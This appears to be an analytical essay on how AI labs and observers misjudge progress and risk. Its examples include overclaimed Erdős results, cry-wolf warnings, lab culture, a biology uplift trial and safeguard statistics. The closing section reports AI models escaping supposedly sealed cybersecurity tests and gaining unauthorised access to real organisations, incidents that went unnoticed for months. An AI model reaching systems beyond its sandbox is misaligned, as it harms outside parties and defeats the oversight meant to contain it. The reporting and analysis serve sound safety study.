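In autumn 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about one of the problems, and it pointed him to a paper containing the answer. He and Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, then found forgotten solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to 11 others, according to Scientific American. Sellke's post accurately described the ten problems as "listed as open". But Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, described them as "previously unsolved" problems that had been open for decades, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

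Readers had good reason to doubt Weil's version that day. Ten solutions at once would have been an extraordinary advance, and the claim came from a company that stood to benefit. Bloom soon replied that the claim was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found references he did not know about. In *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, Nusca (2025) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and that OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck knew what GPT-5 had contributed but still used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions".

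After the collapse, it was reasonable to trust OpenAI's posts less and to return to one's earlier opinion about whether AI could solve open problems. It was also reasonable to think better of GPT-5 as a search tool, since even Bloom called its ability to search the literature impressive. *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) treated the blunder as the latest sign that the company's path to super-intelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". That conclusion is too strong, because the post was evidence of careless checking at OpenAI but gave little evidence of what its next model could do.

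Two hobbyists, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, made a similar mistake that winter. On Christmas morning Barreto announced that an AI model had solved problem 333, but within hours another user found that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that Barreto found it "quite gut-wrenching" to have fallen for this twice. By 4 January he and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728. This time nobody could find an earlier solution, and a separate program certified the logic of the proof.

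Problem 728 was good evidence that a model could solve at least some open problems. The earlier claims had failed because a solution already existed, but this time people had looked for one and found nothing. A reader who had followed the false claims might well have ignored this one anyway. Later that month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had run Gemini on 700 problems marked as open. It solved four and found old solutions to nine, so fewer than 1 in 100 attempts produced anything new.

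On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, a famous claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. Nine leading mathematicians commented on the proof in a companion paper. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the proof to one of the field's best journals without hesitation. The mathematicians had examined the proof themselves, so a reader could no longer justify doubting the result by pointing to Weil's post.

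It still made sense to doubt how often such successes happened. On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more mathematical results, with proofs checked by Lean. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that none of the ten had been peer reviewed. OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many. Readers cannot calculate the success rate without that number.

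A month later Epoch AI supplied the missing number with a test of its own. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the method. Bloom, who had exposed the false claim, chose 68 of the 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write a proof that passed an automatic check in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 and four other models solved none.

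Astra repeated both successes in further attempts with larger budgets, solving one problem in all six attempts and the other in all four. It also solved three problems that it had failed in the official run, but these attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. The test probably understates what Astra can work out, because writing a proof in Lean can take much more work than finding it. The unit distance proof filled 18 pages, and a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

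In September, then, a reader should have believed that the best model could solve an important open problem of this kind, but would fail on nearly all of them at that price. The 3 per cent score did not show what AI could do with more money or a better model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) shows that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them in a release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI. These 17 cannot be compared with Astra's two, because they include work by anyone, with any budget and any number of attempts. But anyone who had dismissed AI in mathematics because of the September score would have been badly out of date within two months.

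### False alarms

Failed warnings may have the same effect as failed promises. Meteorologists call this the cry wolf effect, and they have unusually good data on it because about three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people where false alarms had been more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of false alarms raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent.

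Surveys of responses to tornado warnings have produced conflicting results. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves after a warning. But people's estimates of the false alarm rate did not follow the real rate, so it is unclear how the false alarms could have changed their behaviour. In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States and found no link between a county's real false alarm rate and whether people took shelter. People who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

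The death records deserve more weight than the surveys as evidence of how people behave in real danger, since survey respondents may not remember or admit what they did. But places with many false alarms may also differ from other places in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for. The cry wolf effect is therefore plausible but not certain for tornadoes. It is even harder to say whether it applies to AI, because those warnings come from companies and critics with different interests instead of one weather service.

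People often cite OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 as a false alarm. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model but released only a small version, because it worried that people would use the full one to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. Headlines suggested that the model was too dangerous to release. Critics, including Anima Anandkumar of Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and hype while preventing other researchers from reproducing its work. Defenders replied that the field needed to practise careful release before it had models that were really dangerous.

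OpenAI published larger versions in May and August. That August two graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the full model, made using about $50,000 worth of computing. In November OpenAI released the original and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

This outcome was weak evidence that OpenAI had been alarmist, because the company had warned only of a possibility. Suppose a company is either well calibrated, and warns when the chance of harm is 20 per cent, or alarmist, and warns when it is 1 per cent. The chance that a warning comes to nothing is 80 per cent if the company is well calibrated and 99 per cent if it is alarmist. A reader who began with even odds should lower the chance that the company is well calibrated from 50 to 45 per cent after one such warning, and to 26 per cent after five in a row.

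GPT-2's uneventful release did not show that the danger was imaginary. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations from using its later models to write posts, comments and articles, although using the models did not seem to have gained any of them a much larger audience.

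## How a laboratory's culture shapes judgement

Few researchers judge a result or a warning alone. They hear about it from colleagues, in a workplace that rewards some findings more than others and makes some opinions risky to express. A group can therefore keep believing something that most of its members, working alone, would have seen was wrong.

### Exaggeration and funding

Promises about a technology affect people long before the technology works. They attract money, which pays for jobs, and the people in those jobs then have a reason to defend the promises. The sociology of expectations is the study of this process. Galanos (2023) applied it to AI in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, using documents from earlier periods of hype and interviews from 2017 to 2019 with 25 specialists working on AI in the UK.

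The specialists said that hype can harm their research, because people come to expect or fear more than researchers can deliver. Many also admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to convince investors and get funding. Some wanted to advance AI as a science in the traditional way, while others treated hype as an opportunity and tailored their proposals to whatever the government wanted to fund.

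A researcher who dislikes exaggeration can still have a good reason to exaggerate. Suppose applicants usually inflate their expected results by 25 per cent, and a funder who knows this divides every promise by 1.25. An applicant who honestly reports an expected gain of 10 points will seem to expect 8. To give the funder the right impression, she has to promise 12.5. The funder will correct for the inflation, but a journalist or a new student who reads the proposal will probably take the number literally.

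Galanos makes two objections to the idea of an "AI winter". First, AI is a bundle of applications, not a single technology, and these kept developing while trust and funding were low. Second, the metaphor suggests that winters will return like a season, when the causes included academic rivalry, politics and international competition. Funders did withdraw support twice, but if Galanos is right, a researcher in 1975 who judged the whole field by its funding would have underrated the parts that were still improving.

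### Who is most certain

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a pattern he called the certainty trough. The engineers who produced the figures for a missile's accuracy were uncertain about them because they knew how many assumptions went into them. People who were committed to the missile programme but only used the figures were the most certain. Outsiders who favoured a different weapon, such as bombers, were very doubtful. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the work is therefore high at both ends and dips in the middle.

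One likely reason is that people leave out doubts when they pass on a result. If a researcher knows eight weaknesses in her experiment and each retelling leaves out half of them, her manager hears four, the manager's manager two, and the person who writes the announcement one. Something similar happened in Trehan and Chopra's project, where AI agents judged experiments from other agents' summaries instead of the raw logs.

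OpenAI's false claim about the Erdős problems fits the pattern well. A vice president made it, and an outsider disputed it. Mark Sellke, who had done some of the work, described the work accurately.

People who produce a result are not always aware of its weaknesses. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen, who did fieldwork among American climate modellers, argued in 2005 that some of them had become attached to their models and were worse at seeing the flaws than other atmospheric scientists. In AI, Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained its own sparse autoencoders but still wrongly expected them to do better than simple probes on unfamiliar prompts. MacKenzie's curve was also a sketch based on historical research, so it shows a possible pattern but not how large or common it is.

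A rival explanation is that people inside a laboratory are confident because they have seen unpublished evidence. This is sometimes true. Before OpenAI announced its counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, its staff had a proof that outsiders did not know about, and leading mathematicians later accepted it.

The two explanations make different predictions:

| | Certainty trough | Unpublished evidence |
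|---|---|---|
| Who is most confident | Committed colleagues who did not do the work | The people who have seen the most evidence, usually those who did the work |
| What happens when outsiders can check | The confident colleagues are wrong more often than they expected | The insiders are right about as often as they expected |

A laboratory could test which is closer to the truth by asking people at different distances from the research, before each outside check, how likely a result is to pass. Suppose managers give the results a 90 per cent chance and the researchers who produced them say 60. If 60 out of 100 pass, the managers were overconfident, which fits the trough. If 90 pass, the researchers were too cautious. No laboratory seems to have published such a comparison. METR's staff, who had measured uplift themselves, gave low estimates of their own, which also fits the trough but has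 other possible explanations.

Reporting from late 2026 suggests that private evidence settles some questions better than others. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources disagreed about whether researchers can learn to control such models. Some considered the problem fixable, while others were unconvinced and wanted the companies to stop training new models.

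An outsider should give more weight to insiders' reports of what an unreleased model has done than to their predictions about it, because even people with good access can predict badly. Stephanie Chan, one of the AI company employees who signed an open letter in July 2026, said that for years the pace of progress had surprised her every few months, even though she kept revising her predictions.

### How a community decides what a failure meant

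When an approach fails, researchers still have to agree on what the failure showed. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran studied how they did this for the perceptron in a 1996 article based partly on interviews with participants. He contrasted what happened with what he called the official history, in which Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that neural networks could not work and everyone reasonably abandoned them.

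The proofs concerned perceptrons with a single trainable layer. Rosenblatt's group already knew that these had serious limits and was interested in machines with more layers. Minsky and Papert suspected that adding layers would not help much, but in their book they called this an "intuitive judgment" and said it was important to confirm or reject it. Researchers could take the same mathematics as a reason to study larger networks or to abandon them.

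Olazaran argued that researchers accepted the second reading partly for social reasons. Minsky and Papert belonged to the rival camp, which built programs from symbols and explicit rules and was receiving most of the money. Rosenblatt died in 1971, and others who had worked on similar machines moved to neighbouring subjects such as signal processing. A few researchers continued, but students who wanted a career in AI had little reason to join them. Hardly anyone was still trying to get good results from neural networks, yet the absence of such results seemed to confirm that the approach was hopeless.

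The people who revived neural networks in the 1980s had their own reason to repeat the official history, in which a proof about single-layer machines had stopped the field. If that was true, a method for training several layers removed the obstacle. The story suited both sides, which may help explain why it lasted.

The limits of single-layer perceptrons are mathematical facts, regardless of anyone's career interests. Critics could also point to a decade of broken promises. The mistake was to treat a proof about these networks as if it applied to all neural networks.

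Half a century later the roles had reversed. Darwiche (2017) worried in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* that the success of neural networks was leading people to question investment in other methods, including those that represent knowledge explicitly and reason with it. He thought a field could be "bullied by success" into dropping approaches it would later need.

Darwiche accepted that neural networks worked, but argued that part of their success came from an easier target. Early researchers in machine translation measured how far a program fell short of perfection. By 2017 the main use was on web pages, where a reader who knows no French is glad to get even the general sense, so people effectively measured how far a program was above zero. A method that is only 70 per cent reliable does well by the later standard but fails the earlier one. Its success does not show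 that other methods are useless for tasks that still require the earlier standard.

Part of this assessment is out of date. Darwiche wrote that the translation systems of the time would fail miserably on the early researchers' tests, but neural networks have since improved far more than he seemed to expect. He works on the kind of explicit reasoning he wanted people to keep funding, so under the certainty trough he would count as a doubtful outsider, as would Minsky and Papert in the 1960s.

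His advice about keeping other methods alive has held up better. OpenAI's recent proofs would be much harder to trust without Lean, which follows explicit logical rules. Darwiche pointed out that AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at the board game Go, also combined a neural network with older search techniques.

A community can judge an abandoned method fairly only if somebody has recorded why it failed. In the 1976 paper that introduced wishful mnemonics, Drew McDermott complained that "AI as a field is starving for a few carefully documented failures". He thought several theses would have been better as reports on failures, and that he could learn more from a plain account of why a technique doesn't work than by reading between the lines. He also complained that researchers described an improved version of a program when they had built only a preliminary one, so readers could not tell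 which problems the researchers had solved.

An unrecorded failure also wastes other people's time. If eight teams each spend three months on the same failed approach, a good report by the first could have saved the other seven up to 21 months of work in total. But the first team has to write that report and usually gets little credit for it. Registered reports are one remedy, because they guarantee publication before the results are known. The "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" machine learning workshops have collected negative results since 2020. Google DeepMind's posts on sparse autoencoders are close to what McDermott asked for. A company has less reason to publish a failure if the report would save a competitor three months.

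### Secrecy, deadlines and equity

Companies now build nearly all of the most powerful AI systems, and they can withhold successes as well as failures. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a model's hacking skills could help criminals. But secrecy also means fewer people can find a mistake, and it makes asking an outsider for a second opinion risky for an employee.

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026), the company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information, particularly in work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI. All three had recently posted publicly about AI safety. They published an open letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees and warned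 that the dismissals could discourage staff from speaking openly about risks.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that it had not dismissed the three safety researchers for raising concerns, and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what their letter described. The Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the statement in full. The company has not published the investigation, so outsiders, and perhaps most employees, cannot tell which account is more accurate. Employees who are unsure which criticism is allowed will probably avoid some that is, so the dismissals could discourage criticism even if OpenAI's account is true.

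Release schedules affect judgement less noticeably, by limiting the time for checks. For example, a team might think a new model has a 50 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw, and its tests might have a 20 per cent chance of finding that flaw each day if it exists.

| Days of testing before launch | Chance of finding the flaw if it exists | Chance that a flaw remains if the team finds nothing |
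|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | 34% |
| 10 | 89% | 10% |

In both cases the team can truthfully write that it found no serious flaw. Someone who reads only that sentence cannot tell that the first launch is more than three times as likely to have one.

David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for 12 major launches, resigned and wrote an essay for *The Atlantic* about the pace of the company's work. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his view that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He blamed a culture of people who had succeeded through extreme confidence and who began with "unimpeded optimism" that they could solve problems as they arose. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future systems, made a similar complaint when he left in 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2025).

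Robinson mainly criticised "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. The practice can help a company's judgement, because users quickly show the company where it was wrong. Robinson objects that advanced AI needs safeguards more like those of nuclear power and aviation, where nobody wants to learn from a disaster. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, and it had done both that year.

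Owning shares in their company gives employees a financial reason to believe good news. A researcher whose savings depend on the share price may lose money if a celebrated result turns out to be wrong. The Week's *Anthropic* reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, and that nearly all of its 5,300 employees are now millionaires. Nobody seems to have measured whether employees with more shares judge results less accurately.

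The conditions attached to shares may affect what employees say more than the amount they hold. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The practice became public because Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, refused to sign. A researcher who is already rich and keeps her shares whatever she says can speak frankly with little financial risk.

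### A sense of mission

Idealism can also distort the judgement of employees who do not think mainly of money. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led an internal research infrastructure team, and left in the summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he wrote that the company was founded on a sincere belief that the world would be better off if people who understood the risks of AI developed it. If employees think their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. Zarkesh found it disturbing how reluctant the company seemed to risk falling behind.

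The same belief can affect how people read evidence about competitors. According to *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火*, a summary of the letter by 杨 (2026) for the Chinese site DoNews, when OpenAI published data on the training of its models, Anthropic tended to see a competitive tactic instead of a sincere attempt at cooperation. Zarkesh thought this was partly because a trustworthy OpenAI would weaken the case for Anthropic's acceleration. He said he recognised how far such reasoning had shaped his judgement only after he left, because a bias is harder to see when intelligent, well-meaning colleagues share it.

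If eleven people each judge a question correctly 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 92 per cent of the time. If all eleven reason from the same assumption and make the same errors, they will be right only 70 per cent of the time. They will also be unanimous, which makes them look more reliable than the first group.

Zarkesh is one former employee, and people who leave an organisation may remember it more critically than those who stay. He still credited Anthropic with important research and real sacrifices for safety. The sense of mission does not always outweigh caution. IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* reports that in early December Dario Amodei announced several measures to slow the development of the company's next model for safety reasons.

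Anthropic, by contrast, told investors when it prepared to sell shares that it had a "low-ego, truth-seeking environment", according to Sukheja in *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies why*. A company trying to attract investors would write this whether or not it was true, so the claim is very weak evidence about Anthropic's culture. Its statement in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that AI had not brought a sustained doubling in the pace of progress is better evidence, because a company that wanted only to impress investors might have left it out.

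### Dissent in 2026

In an unusually open protest in July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter warning that AI progress might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that progress, but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

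The letter shows that employees can express worry about AI in public, but it is weaker evidence that they can contradict their employers. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Gold (2026) reported in CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that both companies responded favourably. Employees take little risk by signing alongside their chief executive. The signatories also disagreed among themselves. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

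Other protests were riskier. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and criticised its safety practices, several colleagues who still worked there publicly endorsed his concerns. Curi (2026) reports this in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, along with several cases in which employees may have changed company policy. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that some OpenAI researchers had criticised. Researchers and other employees also said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. Executives had other reasons to change course, including a public backlash against AI, so it is hard to say how much the employees achieved.

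The best researchers can speak relatively freely because companies struggle to replace them. Curi describes pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars for a few of these researchers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* uses the same reasoning to argue that a dozen top researchers could make a company negotiate by threatening to leave. A junior engineer has much less protection, even though she may be the one who knows about a bug in the scoring script.

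Resignations can also make a laboratory more uniform, so that it seems more united even though nobody has changed their mind. In a laboratory of 100 employees, for example, 30 might doubt its direction. If a third of the doubters and a tenth of the others leave every year, and nobody replaces them, doubters will make up only 15 per cent of the staff after three years.

In late November the employees cited in Mills were still anonymous, and several of them said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. They may have feared punishment, which would be understandable after the dismissals at OpenAI, or they may have been legally unable to discuss unreleased models.

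Nearly all of this dissent was about danger, and most of the protesters agreed with their employers that the models were extremely capable. Their protests are therefore poor evidence of whether a researcher can comfortably say that a breakthrough is not real. Someone who warns that AI could escape human control disagrees with company policy but implies that the company's product is powerful, whereas a colleague who says that the new model's best score came from a leaked test is questioning how capable the product is. Public protests may be a bad guide to how often researchers make the second kind of objection, because most people would raise it in a meeting and not in an open letter.

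### Admitting errors

Psychologists have studied frankness in teams outside AI. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School defines psychological safety as a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or asking a basic question, without suffering for it.

Edmondson came to the idea through a study, published in 1996, that compared medication errors across eight hospital units. She expected better-run teams to make fewer errors, but the units with better leadership and working relationships had recorded more. She concluded that their nurses were probably more willing to report mistakes, and interviews by a researcher who did not know the results supported this.

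Such records can be misleading. If one unit makes 10 errors a month and reports 80 per cent of them, while another makes 20 and reports 25 per cent, a manager who counts reports will see 8 errors in the first unit and 5 in the second, and may praise the worse one. If she then criticises the first unit for its 8 errors, its nurses will learn to report fewer. A laboratory that ranks teams by how many results they retract would create the same incentive.

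Edmondson's 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company found that teams whose members felt safer did more to learn from their work, for example by discussing errors and asking for feedback, and performed better. A 2017 review by Lance Frazier and colleagues combined 136 samples from many workplaces and found that psychological safety was linked to learning and performance.

Most of this research relies on one-time surveys, so it can't easily separate cause from effect. Feeling safe may help a team perform well, but a team that performs well may also feel safer because it has fewer embarrassing mistakes to admit. People who like their team may also rate everything about it highly. The benefit may also depend on the type of work. In 2023 Liat Eldor and colleagues reported that very high psychological safety went with worse performance on routine tasks. Research is seldom routine, so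 this may matter less in a laboratory.

A team whose members feel entirely safe speaking up can also be wrong, because people can report only the errors they notice. Zarkesh writes that he failed to see how biased his view of OpenAI's motives was until he had left and talked to people elsewhere. He does not describe being afraid to voice doubts about them. Colleagues who share an assumption are unlikely to expose it, even in frank discussion, and that is a reason to invite someone from a rival laboratory, or a sceptic of the whole approach, to look at the evidence.

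## How misjudged progress distorts judgements of risk

The danger from an AI system depends on what it can do and how well its safeguards work. People may overrate a capability, and therefore the danger, because a test score looks impressive, or underrate a capability because their first attempts to elicit it failed. They may also overrate a safeguard because nothing has gone wrong so far.

Errors in judging a model's capabilities and its safeguards can cancel out, so that neither is noticed. Suppose a company gives a model a 10 per cent chance of being able to cause a certain harm and expects its safeguards to fail 1 per cent of the time, so it puts the risk at 1 in 1,000. If the true chance is 2 per cent and the safeguards fail 5 per cent of the time, the risk is still 1 in 1,000. But when a later model can certainly cause the harm, the company will expect a risk of 1 per cent when the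 real risk is 5 per cent.

### A biology trial that surprised the forecasters

By 2025 the best language models outscored experts on some written tests of laboratory biology, and many people feared that these models could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, who worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

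The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks, which stood in for the steps of making a virus. Four people with language models completed all three, compared with five people without them.

| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

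The forecasters overestimated how many novices would finish, especially with AI. They expected AI to raise the share who finished by 15 percentage points, but a standard calculation from the counts puts the true difference between a drop of about 10 points and a gain of about 7.

But nine successes are too few to show much about the relative effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so people with AI may have been anywhere from about a quarter as likely to finish as the others to more than two and a half times as likely. The forecasters' ratio of 2.25 (27 divided by 12) lies inside that interval.

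Hong and colleagues calculated that, because so few people finished, their trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would therefore miss a real doubling about 64 per cent of the time. If AI had no effect, the trial would find no significant difference about 95 per cent of the time. A reader who first thought a doubling and no effect equally likely should still give the doubling about a 40 per cent chance after learning only that the difference was not significant.

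Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at keeping human cells alive, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in a model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

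The trial doesn't show how large the risk is now, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. The models it tested are more than a year old, and people have become more practised at using them. Novices also could not always tell when a model gave them the wrong DNA sequence, which a trained biologist might notice. On the other hand, the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, which someone working in secret would have to find. The result is good evidence that people overrated what mid-2025 models could do for beginners. Overrating a danger can also do harm if warnings that come to nothing, as with GPT-2, make people ignore later ones. But anyone who cites the 5.2 per cent today as proof that AI can't help is probably underrating what AI can do.

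### Abilities that testers fail to bring out

In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that a version of GPT-3 solved 17.7 per cent of a set of arithmetic word problems, and 78.7 per cent when they added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. The model had not changed, so anyone who had tested it only with the first prompt would have missed most of its ability. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra more recently scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 when it used OpenAI's own memory features.

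The participants in the biology trial may not have been good at what researchers call elicitation, which means bringing out what a model can do. In the AI group, 40 per cent never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. However, participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so extra use of the same models would not necessarily have helped.

Failing to elicit an ability from a model is evidence that the model lacks it, but often weak evidence. Suppose a model has an even chance of having a dangerous ability, and each method of testing would reveal the ability 30 per cent of the time if it were present. Four independent failures lower the chance that the model has it from 50 to 19 per cent. If all four methods relied on the same unsuitable software, the failures count as little more than one, and the chance falls only to about 41 per cent.

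The company policies described in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi argues that no team of testers can match what the whole internet will get out of a model after release, so companies should set their danger thresholds with a safety margin. If one user in 10,000 would discover a technique, a team of 50 testers has about a 0.5 per cent chance of finding it. Among a million users, about 100 would find it, and any of them could publish it.

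The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how much margin to leave above a test score, and a company that leaves too much will overrate every model. The testers' record of scores can help. If each extra week of work still raises a model's score by several points, the latest score is only a minimum estimate of what the model can do. The score is more likely to be near the model's limit if three teams using different methods have all stopped at about the same level.

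### How people get used to a failing safeguard

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the third error in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which examines the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and its crew of seven in January 1986. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the design was supposed to keep hot gas from reaching them. In 1981 engineers found that gas had damaged a ring on the second shuttle flight. They studied the damage, concluded that the seal still had a safety margin, and kept flying. When later flights had similar or worse damage, the engineers and managers compared it with the damage they had already accepted.

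Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. A group departs from its own standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure gradually becomes the new standard. She thought that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules and had not knowingly gambled with lives, and that each step had seemed reasonable compared with the one before.

The flight record also contained a warning that people missed. On the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. Those discussing the launch compared the temperatures of only the flights with damaged rings, so they saw no pattern. The full record shows ring damage on all four of the coldest launches but on only three of the warmer ones. *Challenger* launched in much colder weather than any earlier flight.

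Experiments suggest that people relax after a near miss even when they haven't had years to get used to the risk. In safety research, a near miss is a good outcome that depended on luck. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA staff to rate the manager of a space mission. Everyone read about the same decisions, but the outcome varied: the mission succeeded, failed, or survived a problem only by chance. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission had failed.

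In a second experiment, Dillon and Tinsley asked people to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a dangerous storm. Everyone received the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. People in that group were more likely to choose to drive. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

Surviving a danger is usually only weak evidence of safety. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a rover is sturdy, in which case a storm would wreck it 10 per cent of the time, and an 80 per cent chance that it is fragile, in which case a storm would wreck it 40 per cent of the time. The overall risk in the first storm is 34 per cent. If the rover survives, the risk in the next storm is still 32 per cent.

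Near misses can also make people more careful, depending on how they interpret them. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used stories about a house and a cruise in the path of a hurricane, and an oil rig in a storm. People took more risks if they saw the near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. All the experiments used imaginary decisions, so they do not show how large the effect is among engineers who deal with a real hazard every day.

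### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose a company tests a safeguard 300 times without an incident. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 clean tests in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. Higher rates would make the clean record even less likely, so the company can rule out rates above about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests gives a quick approximation of this upper limit. A rate of 1 per cent would still mean about 100 incidents in 10,000 uses.

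| Clean tests | Highest failure rate still plausible | Incidents in 10,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | about 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But the limits themselves can be too low if any of three assumptions is wrong. The tests must be independent, so running one prompt 300 times doesn't count as 300 tests. Someone must also notice any incident that occurs. If monitoring catches only a fifth of incidents, 300 clean tests allow a rate of about 5 per cent instead of 1. Above all, the tests must resemble real use.

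### The incidents at Anthropic

Those assumptions failed at Anthropic in 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a sealed test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations in six of those runs. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that had built the tests knew this.

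The lack of known incidents before July was weak evidence of safety because nobody had looked closely enough. The two affected organisations that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed anything either. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and expressed doubt that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first review had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

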